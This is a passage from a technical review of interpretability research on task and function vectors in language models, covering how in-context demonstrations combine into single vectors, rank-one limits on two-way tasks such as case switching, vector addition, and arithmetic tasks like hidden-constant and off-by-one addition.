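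For translation, then, the model can stop reading the examples about halfway through its layers, well before it has finished the task. A single vector might still not be enough, because by then information from the examples could have spread to every word of the sentence being translated.

### Adding up single examples

If information from separate demonstrations does come together in one state, it should be possible to see how they combine. Wang and colleagues tested this with function vectors, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. For each demonstration in a prompt, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others and extracted a vector. They then tried to rebuild the vector for the full prompt as a weighted sum:

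v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is the full function vector, v₁ to vₙ are the vectors from single demonstrations, and the weights w₁ to wₙ depend on position. The researchers fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so they couldn't adjust the sum for each prompt.

The match was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Part of this similarity reflects what all prompts for a task have in common, since sums built from the wrong prompts' vectors often scored 0.80 to 0.85. Stronger evidence is that when Wang and colleagues added the rebuilt vectors to bare prompts, they recovered most of the accuracy that the original function vectors produced. In a smaller test with 20 demonstrations, the rebuilt vectors were 82% to 112% as effective as the originals.

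The model gives more weight to informative examples. Wang and colleagues also built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. For instance, "let → let" could illustrate either the past tense or plain copying, while "make → made" can only be the past tense. In prompts with ten examples, the three clear ones drew 32% of the relevant attention when the demonstrations couldn't attend to one another, and 61% when they could. The model therefore compares the demonstrations to weight them, but the result still ends up in one vector.

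This counts against the idea that using several demonstrations always requires the model to keep them separate. But none of Wang and colleagues' ten tasks is a threshold or counting rule. Five are ordinary mappings: capitals, athletes' sports, the countries of national parks, past tenses and French translations. The other five mix clear and ambiguous examples of past tenses, capitalisation, translation into French or Japanese, and conversion between Chinese scripts. One clear example can identify any of these tasks, whereas even the most informative example of a threshold task only narrows the range of possible cutoffs.

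A sum could still work for thresholds, as the voting example shows, if each demonstration's vector represented the cutoffs it allows. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise treats a task vector as a linear combination of demonstrations, but its theory also identifies limits on what such a vector can do. Applying Wang and colleagues' method to the string rule would show which part fails. If the sum matched the full vector but neither worked in a bare prompt, the model would be combining the examples without producing a usable rule.

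### Replaying what the model reads

A model might need information from the demonstrations at many layers without needing the demonstrations themselves. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, separated these two needs by recording what each attention head takes from the demonstrations. For any head and token, the output in a few-shot run is

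u = w × u′ + b

where u′ is the output the head would give if it couldn't attend to the demonstrations, w is the share of its attention that goes to other tokens, and b is what it takes from the demonstrations. The equation is exact. It follows from splitting the head's weighted average into two parts.

Xiong and colleagues recorded w and b at every layer, averaged them over several queries, and applied the averages to prompts without demonstrations. They did this at the words of the query, the last token before the answer, and each token of the answer. Because w multiplies what the head computes from the new query, the effect changes with the query even though the stored averages stay the same.

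The experiments compared this method with task vectors, function vectors and two other methods on four Qwen3 and Llama models. The eight tasks included translation, converting to upper case, reversing, removing duplicates and solving mathematical problems. The method gave the best overall results and the highest accuracy on nearly every combination of task and model where demonstrations helped. On simple tasks such as upper case, ordinary task vectors recovered much of the benefit of the demonstrations.

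On tasks where this method works, the model doesn't have to consult the demonstrations for each query, because an average of earlier readings is enough. A single task vector falls short on them because it isn't delivered to enough places. The method should do worse on a lookup like the one Gao and Gao describe, where a head takes "foo" from the prompt for one query and "bar" for another. Averaging b over both kinds of query would blend the two labels, leaving little to favour the right one. Xiong and colleagues' eight tasks include no arbitrary labels, thresholds or counting, so they don't test this case.

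## Can one vector carry rules that interact?

Some tasks apply different rules to different queries. Switching the case of a letter turns "a" into "A" but "B" into "b", so the model needs two rules and a condition that selects between them. (Threshold rules also depend on a condition.) Perhaps one vector can hold either rule, but not both rules together with the condition. If so, the limit is in the vector itself, and making the vector from more or better demonstrations would not help.

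The most detailed argument for a limit on what one task vector can carry comes from *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, by Dong, Jiang and colleagues. They conjecture that a task vector acts as a single demonstration that combines the ones in the prompt. They first called this the linear combination conjecture, and the 2026 version of the paper describes task vectors as "representative demonstrations".

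### One blended demonstration

The argument uses linear attention, a simplified form of attention in which the weights don't have to add up to one. Suppose that the inputs and outputs are vectors and that the task is an unknown matrix W, with y = Wx. The model sees n demonstrations. To estimate W, it can start from a matrix of zeros and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Apart from a constant factor, the result is

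W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ = YXᵀ

where the columns of X and Y are the demonstrated inputs and outputs. One layer of linear attention can apply this estimate to a query x:

W′x = (x₁·x)y₁ + … + (xₙ·x)yₙ

Each demonstration's answer counts in proportion to how closely its input matches the query.

A task vector, according to the conjecture, replaces all the demonstrations with one blended input, Xβ, and one blended output, Yβ, where β is a list of weights. The estimate becomes

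W′ = Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ

and the prediction is (Xβ·x)Yβ. The part in brackets is a single number, so the prediction lies along the line through Yβ whatever the query is. A matrix with this property has rank one. Blending the demonstrations first means that the model can no longer compare the query with each input separately.

The evidence for the first part of the conjecture, that the vector is a blend, is fairly good. Dong and colleagues analysed small linear transformers for prompts with an arrow between input and output, and found solutions in which the model forms a weighted sum of the demonstrations at the arrow. The trained models' matrices had the predicted structure. In a real language model, changing a late demonstration altered the extracted vector more than changing an early one, also as predicted. Wang and colleagues rebuilt function vectors from single demonstrations, which also suggests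 that the vector is a blend.

The second part, that the model uses the blend as one demonstration, has less support. In the linear transformers, an inserted vector did about as well as one demonstration, but this test used only tasks whose matrix W had rank one, so it couldn't show whether vectors fail on tasks of higher rank.

A task vector can be roughly equivalent to several demonstrations on simple tasks, but to little more than one on two-way tasks. In Llama 13B, a vector alone scored 85.2% on linguistic tasks such as changing verb forms, compared with 56.2% for one demonstration and 84.0% for three. On two-way tasks, it scored 50.7%, between the scores for one demonstration (44.8%) and two (56.5%). In Pythia 12B, the vector scored 42.3% on two-way tasks, almost the same as one demonstration (41.9%).

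### The rank-one proof

A two-way mapping requires W to turn x into y and y back into x. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can do this for non-zero vectors only if y = x or y = −x:

1. Any rank-one matrix has the form W = abᵀ, so Wv = (b·v)a for every vector v.
2. Since y = Wx and x = Wy, both x and y are multiples of a. Write x = sa and y = ta, where s and t are not zero.
3. Applying W to x gives t = s(b·a), and applying it to y gives s = t(b·a).
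4. Combining these gives s = s(b·a)². So b·a is either 1 or −1, and y is either x or −x.

A two-dimensional example shows how blending loses the rule. Let "a" be the vector (1, 0) and "A" the vector (0, 1), with one demonstration in each direction. Kept separate, the two demonstrations give

W′ = [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix swaps the two letters correctly. If the vector blends the demonstrations with equal weights, both the blended input and the blended output are (½, ½), and the estimate is

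W′ = [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼]

Now both queries give (¼, ¼), which favours neither "a" nor "A". If all the weight is on the first demonstration, "a" correctly gives "A", but "A" gives a vector of zeros.

### Two-way tasks in Llama 7B

To test whether language models have the same difficulty, Dong and colleagues combined ordinary tasks with their inverses. A prompt might contain "a → A, B → b, c → C", followed by the query "D". The table gives accuracies for Llama 7B with ten demonstrations, listed as few-shot / patched.

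| Task | Forward | Backward | Two-way | One direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.50 |
| English and French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.42 |
| English and Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.39 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 | 0.49 |
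| Present and past | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Present and past participle | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 | – |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 | – |

The benchmark in the last column is calculated as half of the better one-way patched accuracy. A vector would score this if it handled one direction as usual and failed on every query in the other, assuming half the queries come from each direction. Over the eight tasks that join two directions, the benchmark averages 0.45 and the two-way vectors average 0.42, so there is little evidence that these vectors carry the condition.

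Three of these rows are weak evidence because the model had hardly learned the two-way task from its demonstrations. Its few-shot accuracy was 0.54 for French, 0.52 for past tenses and 0.55 for past participles, not far above the benchmark. The most informative rows are letter case, "-ing" forms and plurals, where few-shot accuracy was at least 0.76.

Letter case is the clearest of these, since the model answered every query correctly when given demonstrations. According to Dong and colleagues, the patched model could still name the right letter but confused upper and lower case. The vector must therefore have conveyed most of the task, including that the answer is the same letter as the query, but not which case to use.

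Dong and colleagues say copying and antonyms get good results because they are the two exceptions in their proof. In copying, the output y equals the input x, and they treat antonyms as y = −x.

### What the pretrained model has to supply

Taken literally, the rank-one limit would rule out far more than two-way tasks. If every prediction lies along one line, no vector could make a model answer "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, or convert the 26 lowercase letters to their capitals. Yet Llama 7B's vector for the letter task scored 0.91.

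The exceptions don't fit the literal reading either. The proof concerns a single pair of vectors, and a rank-one matrix can copy only vectors that lie along one line. Copying a whole alphabet requires a matrix of much higher rank, unless the model represents all the letters along the same line. The same is true of reversing many unrelated adjectives.

Most of each mapping must therefore come from the pretrained weights, and the vector only has to make the later layers use it. Copying needs even less, because a transformer's skip connections carry each token's state forward and add every layer's output to it.

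Skip connections also weaken the argument about letter case. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the model adds the query itself to the prediction, giving x + W′x. Give the first demonstration a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. The blended input is then (1, −1), the blended output is (−1, 1), and

W′ = [−1 1; 1 −1]

This matrix has rank one, but x + W′x turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0), so it switches the case. The same update could work for the whole alphabet if the model stored case along one direction and the letter's identity along others, because it would reverse the case without changing the letter.

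So low rank alone can't explain why the case-switching vector failed. Part of the difficulty here is finding the right weights, since lower-to-upper demonstrations need the opposite sign from upper-to-lower ones. In the linear transformers that Dong and colleagues analysed, the weights depend only on a demonstration's position in the prompt, so they can't match each demonstration's direction when the order is random. A real model is less restricted, but it may never have learned to combine demonstrations this way.

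Antonyms show that one vector can trigger a two-way mapping. Todd and colleagues point out that their antonym vector, as with the days of the week, can't work by adding a fixed offset, because adding it twice would have to lead back to the original word. The vector had almost no effect when they added it in the last layers, so it seems to depend on computations in the layers after it is added.

Later layers can evidently use the same vector differently depending on the query, if they have learned a suitable procedure in training. Han and colleagues, in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a related pattern across several model families. As a model learns to represent tasks separately, it also develops what they call conditional decoding algorithms for carrying them out. Opposites are common in ordinary text, so a procedure for them is useful in training,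 probably much more so than one for switching the case of any letter.

Llama 7B can still switch case when the demonstrations are in the prompt. It may do this by a form of nearest-neighbour matching, as in the formula for W′x, where the model matches a lower-case query to the lower-case inputs and copies the case of their answers. It would then need the demonstrations but no separate condition. On two-way tasks, the explanation that one vector can't hold interacting rules therefore overlaps with the explanation that the model has to keep reading its examples.

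As with counting, a trained vector could help separate them. Dong and colleagues tested only extracted vectors, and Yang and colleagues trained vectors for only one task of this kind, antonyms.

### One direction at a time in GPT-2

Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, trained vectors on many of the same word pairs, but in one direction at a time. The experiments used two older models, GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL, and compared three substitutes for ten demonstrations. The first was an ordinary extracted vector, which scored at most 0.10 on every task. The second was a single trained vector for each task. The third was a small network that summarised the demonstrations, took the query's hidden state as input and produced a different update for each query. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2-large.

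| Task | Demonstrations | Trained vector | Query-dependent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Present to past | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Past to present | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Singular to plural | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Antonyms | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The trained vectors are further evidence against the literal rank-one limit. One fixed vector produced the right "-ing" form for more than half of the new verbs, although each verb has a different answer. When converting past tense to present, GPT-2 did much better with a fixed vector than with ten examples, so it had an ability that the examples failed to bring out.

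Jhingran attributes the remaining gap between the trained vector and the query-dependent update to the rank limit. But the network that produced the query-dependent update also had 2.6 million trainable parameters, far more than a single vector, and learned from all nine tasks together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of query dependence.

Antonyms are a bigger problem for the theory. If they are an exception to the proof, a vector should handle them easily, but in GPT-2-large both the trained vector and the network scored well below the demonstrations. Training the network on antonyms alone, with twice the width and twice as much training, raised its score only from 0.35 to 0.36. Jhingran proposes that rules can be moved out of the prompt but memorised pairs cannot. That doesn't hold for language models in general, since capitals are also memorised pairs and their vectors work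 well in many larger models. GPT-2 may have learned antonyms less reliably and depend more on its examples to retrieve them.

An update that depends on the query might solve two-way tasks, because it could push "a" towards upper case and "B" towards lower case. Jhingran's results don't show whether this works, because the network's demonstrations always went in one direction and it never had to choose the direction from the query. The network also scored close to zero on tasks left out of its training, which suggests that it learned to select among known tasks rather than build new ones.

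### Inserting several vectors

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should act as several demonstrations and remove the rank-one limit. Dong and colleagues tested this by patching in a separate vector at every arrow in the prompt, all at the same layer. A prompt with N demonstrations has N + 1 arrows, counting the one after the query. They made each vector from a different ten-example prompt. The table gives average accuracy on two-way tasks in Llama 13B.

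| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.27% | 50.67% | – |
| 1 | 44.76% | 60.44% | 61.78% |
| 2 | 56.49% | 62.44% | 64.49% |
| 3 | 62.18% | 66.53% | 68.13% |
| 4 | 67.16% | 70.44% | 72.53% |

The extra vectors added between 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points. Keeping one vector and adding a single visible demonstration raised accuracy by almost ten points, from 50.67% to 60.44%. In Pythia 12B, the extra vectors added less than one point at every prompt length. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated trials, though they were positive in all eight comparisons.

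The gains are also not clearly specific to two-way tasks. In Llama 13B, two-way tasks gained the most on average, but with one demonstration in the prompt, factual tasks gained more (from 79.5% to 81.3%). In Pythia, factual tasks gained more than two-way tasks on average. A remedy for the rank limit should have mainly helped the tasks that need a higher rank.

Dong and colleagues suggest that the gains are small because the model relies mostly on the last arrow, the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. They cite Hendel and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tasks, in which a vector inserted at the last arrow usually overrode the demonstrations. The model may hardly have used the other vectors, so the small gains are weak evidence against the theory.

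Every vector also came from a prompt that mixed the two directions, so each may have lacked the condition in the same way. A more informative test would place an "upper case" vector at one arrow and a "lower case" vector at another, each after a matching example. If the model used the one that matched the query, the separate vectors would supply what the blended vector lacked.

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) also report, in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask. This finding fits tasks made up of separate parts more directly than it fits case switching, where each answer is a single letter.

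### One vector for a mixture of tasks

A vector can carry two tasks at once if neither has to be chosen over the other. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. One prompt showed sums of two-digit numbers written in numerals, English, French or Spanish. When asked for 91 + 83, Llama 3 70B put almost all its probability on the four correct answers (52%, 13%, 11% and 22%).

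The researchers then looked at the task vectors in Llama 3 8B. Vectors from mixed prompts lay roughly between the vectors for the separate tasks, and nearer to the task with more examples. They also made mixtures directly, by averaging two vectors:

v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of the first task. When they patched the average into a new prompt, both tasks' answers received some probability. Compared with a real mixed prompt, irrelevant answers received more probability, and the balance between the two tasks followed λ less closely. With translation into German and Italian, irrelevant answers together received a large share of the probability, though the two correct translations were usually still the most likely.

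A mixture is much easier to carry than a conditional rule. In an idealised mixture, the probability of an answer y to a query x is

p(y | x) = λp₁(y | x) + (1 − λ)p₂(y | x)

with the same λ for every query. Suppose the first task is converting to upper case and the second is converting to lower case. For the query "a", the first task favours "A" and the second favours "a". If λ is above one half, the model will always answer with a capital, which is right for lower-case queries and wrong for the others. If λ is below one half, it will make the opposite mistakes. No fixed value of λ gives more than 50% accuracy when the two kinds of query are equally common.

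Case switching needs λ to depend on the query, with λ = 1 for "a" and λ = 0 for "B". Given the mixture results, the main difficulty seems to be linking the query to the rule that applies to it, rather than holding two rules in one vector. Llama 7B's patched accuracy of 0.55, with errors that have the right letter in the wrong case, is close to what a mixture would produce.

Models also seem to mix tasks without being trained to. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each demonstrated only one task. When they then gave it prompts with equal numbers of examples from two tasks, it divided its probability about equally between the two answers. If models blend conflicting examples by default, a two-way prompt could produce a blended vector even when the model can solve the task by using the examples directly.

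Separate accuracies for lower-case and upper-case queries would show whether Llama 7B's vector is a mixture. An even blend should get about half of each kind right, while a vector that encoded only one direction would get nearly all of one kind right and nearly all of the other wrong. Both would average about 50%, so the overall score can't distinguish between them.

### Adding vectors together

Some rules do combine in one vector, and simple addition is sometimes enough to combine them. Todd and colleagues wanted a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list. They took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for giving the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item:

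last capital = last item + first capital − first item

The subtraction is meant to cancel "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". They compared this sum with a function vector extracted from demonstrations of the combined task. The table gives the accuracies in GPT-J. Each task applies to the last item in a list.

| Task on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Sum of vectors |
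|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| First letter, capitalised | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Company behind a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The sum did better than the extracted vector on every task except French translation, and better than ten demonstrations on three of the eight. One vector can therefore carry two instructions even when extraction from the combined task gives a poor result. But addition is unreliable, since it failed badly on past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works when the instructions trigger separate mechanisms, such as one that finds the right item and another that changes it.

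Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, show a similar pattern. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, made vectors for tasks about a single property of an object, such as its colour or size. They added two of these vectors and compared the sum with a vector from demonstrations of the combined task, and with a sum of randomly chosen property vectors. These are some of their results for the model IDEFICS-8B on CLEVR, a set of images of simple objects:

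| Combined properties | Vector from the combined task | Sum of property vectors | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and material | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Size and position | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Colour and size | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Shape and colour | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Colour, size and material | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Shape, colour and position | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The correct sum beat the random one on every combination they report for this model, though some scores varied widely between runs. The match was weaker in the two other models they tried. The answers in their example prompts are yes or no, such as "no" for "red cube". If all the tasks have this form, guessing would score about 50%, and several of the sums would do only slightly better.

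Questions such as "red cube" involve some interaction because the answer depends on the colour and shape together, but the model checks the same properties for every query. Likewise, every query in the list tasks requires the model to find the last item and then change it. Case switching differs from both because the query determines which of two opposite instructions applies.

One could also test addition on that kind of task by adding GPT-J's "upper case" and "lower case" vectors and giving the model both uppercase and lowercase letters. If the sum acts as a mixture, the model should name the right letter but get its case right only about half the time. Case accuracy well above half would mean that the later layers can apply whichever instruction fits the input.

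## What do arithmetic tasks show?

Counting, threshold rules and case switching all require a model to infer something from the demonstrations and then compute an answer for the query, so either step could be responsible when a vector fails on them. Arithmetic helps to separate the two. Given "5 → 12, 20 → 27, 31 →", a model has to infer that the constant is 7, but the calculation is ordinary addition. Given "12 + 34 = 46, 11 + 22 =", it only has to calculate. Given "1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 =", it has to infer an unfamiliar extra step and apply it to a sum it already knows how to compute.

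### Adding a hidden constant

In some models, one vector can carry a hidden constant almost perfectly. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on adding a constant k, between 1 and 30, to numbers between 1 and 100. With five demonstrations, the model was right 87% of the time. Without demonstrations, the query "31 →" gives no clue to k, whereas "iPhone 5 →" suggests that the answer might be a company. A vector for the addition task therefore has to supply k itself, and guessing k would be right only about once in 30 attempts.

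Hu and colleagues used function vectors but chose the attention heads by gradient descent. They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a weight between 0 and 1, then optimized the weights to produce correct answers on bare prompts while keeping most of them at zero. This left 33 heads. For each k, they built a function vector from those heads' outputs on 100 five-shot prompts and inserted it as Todd and colleagues had done.

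| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 0.87 |
| Vector from the 33 heads | 0.85 |
| The same, with only three heads carrying k | 0.79 |
| The same, with those three heads reduced to six dimensions each | 0.76 |
| Vector from 33 heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' method | 0.31 |

The first vector's recovery ratio is 98%. The search for heads used correct answers for only 25 of the 30 constants. On the other five, a weighted version of the vector scored 0.87, compared with 0.92 from demonstrations, so the method's success was not limited to the constants it was trained on.

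For the third row of the table, the researchers replaced the outputs of 30 of the 33 heads with averages over all 30 constants. These averages could still convey that the answer is a number, but not which constant k to add. The remaining three heads, in layers 13 and 15 of 32, supplied k. They matter in ordinary few-shot runs too. When the researchers averaged away k in these three heads but left the demonstrations in the prompt, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43. Doing the same to three of the other heads usually made almost no difference.

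In each head, four of the six dimensions vary with k in repeating cycles of 2, 5 or 10. A dimension with a cycle of 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it can encode the last digit of k but not its size. The other two dimensions have cycles of 25 and 50, so they change slowly enough to tell 3, 13 and 23 apart. When Hu and colleagues removed the four faster dimensions from the strongest head's output, the model got the last digit wrong much more often. When they kept only those four, the last digit was usually right even when the whole answer was wrong.

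This code resembles the one that models use for ordinary addition. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a process similar to combining angles on a clock face. The vector may therefore only need to provide k in a form that the model's existing addition procedure can use.

The constant k is also easy to condense into one vector because a single demonstration is enough to determine it. Hu and colleagues traced the signal in the three heads back to the answer tokens, where each demonstration contributed its own difference, y − x, even when the prompt mixed different constants. When all the demonstrations shared one constant, the signals from the others tended to offset errors in any one. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which single examples add up to one vector. A threshold is harder to build this way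 because no single example determines it.

### When the vector beats the demonstrations

Results from two smaller models show that inferring the constant k can be harder than adding it. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B and its instruction-tuned version and again found three main heads. They then let only one head carry k and multiplied its output by five.

| Model | Five demonstrations | One head, scaled up | Heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' method |
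|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The base model added the constant correctly 95% of the time once it had a clean, strong signal for k, so its few-shot score of 0.64 must mostly reflect trouble extracting k from five examples or passing it on strongly enough. Averaging over 100 prompts probably removes much of the error that any single prompt introduces. The researchers chose the scaling factor that gave the highest accuracy, which slightly inflates the vector's result, but no scaling factor could produce 95% if the later layers could not add.

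Results were weaker for Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 0.91 from demonstrations but only 0.61 with the best weighted vector, and 0.29 when just three heads carried k. Only one of its three main heads had the repeating code. Hu and colleagues suspect that the other two lack it because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while the Llama models treat every number below 100 as one token. The splitting could also lower Qwen's scores, because writing an answer such as 58 takes two steps.

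### Shifting a month

Moving forward by a fixed number of months is also a hidden-constant task, except that December leads back to January. An August 2026 forum post describes vectors for all 12 shifts, from zero to 11 months, in Llama 3.2 3B. The experimenters extracted them from prompts such as "March → June, April → July", sometimes using all 12 months in the examples and sometimes only a few.

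The vectors passed three common checks. The model could do the task from demonstrations. Vectors made from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98. Inserting the vectors also raised zero-shot accuracy, from 0.08 to 0.26 even with the worst set.

The individual answers, however, showed that many vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever the intended shift. To measure this, the experimenters subtracted the share of answers that named a neighbouring month from the share of correct answers. They left out shifts of zero, one and 11 months, where the right answer is the query month or its neighbour. A score of +1 means that the vector always produces the right shift, and −1 means that it always produces a neighbouring month.

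| Months used in the examples | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Correct minus neighbouring |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 0.54 | −0.94 |

With September to December, 95% of the answers were neighbouring months. The average accuracy of 0.26 does not show this, because a vector that gave correct answers only for shifts of zero, one and 11 would already score 0.25, or three out of 12.

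The vectors made from all 12 months computed the shift to some extent, but those made from six or four months mostly didn't. The model had probably inferred the shift from the demonstrations, because it did better when they used fewer months and could apply the shift to months they didn't include. The constant was available in the few-shot run but somehow missing from the vector.

The choice of heads may be part of the reason. The experimenters used Todd and colleagues' method. In the same model, that method scored only 0.10 on hidden-constant addition, while Hu and colleagues' choice of heads reached 0.75 without any scaling. Trying 672 combinations of layer and strength did not fix the faulty vectors, but such a search can't recover information that the chosen heads never carried. But poor head selection doesn't fully explain why the results worsened as the examples became less varied.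 Hendel and colleagues' overwriting method did no better, and gave a negative score for every set of months. Because all these results come from one model and one family of tasks, they are more useful as a warning about how to score vectors than as evidence that months can't be condensed.

Hu and colleagues averaged accuracy over 30 constants, so their results are much less vulnerable to this problem. A vector that worked for only two or three constants could not have scored 0.85.

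### Adding two given numbers

Zheng and colleagues tested ordinary two-digit addition in Llama 3 8B, with prompts such as "12+34 = 46. 15+27 = 42. 11+22 =". Patching one vector into a bare prompt gave an accuracy of 0.50, and patching local vectors at the answer tokens gave 0.61. They interpreted the gap as a sign that local vectors matter more on compositional tasks.

Each score comes from only 100 samples. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

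√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The gap of 0.11 is about 1.6 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.25, so it is within sampling error. If both methods answered the same 100 problems, a paired comparison could be more precise, but it would require knowing how many problems they disagreed on. Zheng and colleagues say that their gaps between local and global patching are significant over five random seeds, but they give no separate test for addition.

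A bigger problem is that Zheng and colleagues report no baseline for this task, either zero-shot or few-shot. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough substitute. The same model got 96.2% of sums right when given two numbers between 0 and 100 and no demonstrations. The plus sign already identifies the task, so a vector has almost nothing to restore. If the model does about as well on Zheng and colleagues' bare prompts, the patch destroyed nearly half of the model's existing ability to add, rather than recovering half of it.

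Answer length probably doesn't cause the failure. Zheng and colleagues describe the task as multi-token generation, but *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) explains that Llama 3 8B typically writes numbers of up to three digits as one token.

Overwriting the last token at the wrong layer is a more plausible cause. Mamidanna and colleagues examined how Llama 3 8B adds three numbers. After a chosen number of layers, they replaced each token's hidden state with its average over prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The last token's average is much like an averaged task vector, because it encodes that the prompt is an addition problem but not which numbers to add. The later layers could still get the individual numbers from the other tokens.

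Replacing the states after 15 of the 32 layers did little harm, but replacing them after 16 made accuracy collapse. The model also kept nearly all its accuracy when the last token could attend to the other tokens only in the sixteenth and seventeenth layers, with the rest of the sum computed at the last token alone. A vector inserted before those layers should leave addition intact, while one inserted after the sixteenth would erase numbers already collected in the last token's state. Zheng and colleagues don't specify the layer for their addition test, so this remains a possible explanation. An easy way to check it would be to add the vector to the state instead of overwriting it.

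Word problems show a different limit. Xiong and colleagues included GSM8K, a set of math problems that models solve by writing out their reasoning. Each problem uses familiar operations and states what to find.

| Model | Zero-shot | Task vector | Few-shot | Baseline-subtracted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 41.3% | 80.1% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.2% | 59.1% | 70.0% | 8% |
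| Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 73.7% | 90.8% | 47% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.5% | 81.1% | 89.4% | 44% |

The models already solve many of these problems without demonstrations, so the demonstrations probably help less with the arithmetic than with how to reach and present an answer. The model may need that help to continue while it writes. On Qwen3 4B, Xiong and colleagues' own method, which reproduces the effect of the demonstrations at many tokens, scored 86.2%. When they stopped applying it to the tokens of the answer, the score fell to 77.3%, close to the zero-shot level.

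### Inferring an unfamiliar step

Off-by-one addition requires a model to add one to the usual sum, which contradicts ordinary arithmetic. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested six models on prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", whose intended answer is 7. All six improved with more demonstrations, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight. In Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers studied most closely, accuracy on single-digit problems rose from 33% with four demonstrations to 86% with 16.

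Gemma seems to compute the ordinary sum first and then add one. At each demonstration's answer, one group of heads detects that the answer differs from the sum the model predicted. At the final equals sign, a second group retrieves this information and shifts the new answer by one. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with outputs from ordinary addition prompts, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

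The researchers also added the heads' outputs to simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head raised the score of the next number up, another raised the scores of all larger digits, and others lowered the score of the original number or the one below it. Together, the outputs of nine heads favoured 4 over 3. The extra step therefore transfers at least partly from one prompt to another. But Ye and colleagues report changes in each digit's score, not accuracy. Some of these heads are also so close to the end of the model that their outputs may partly depend on the number being increased, so it isn't clear that one fixed vector would work for every sum.

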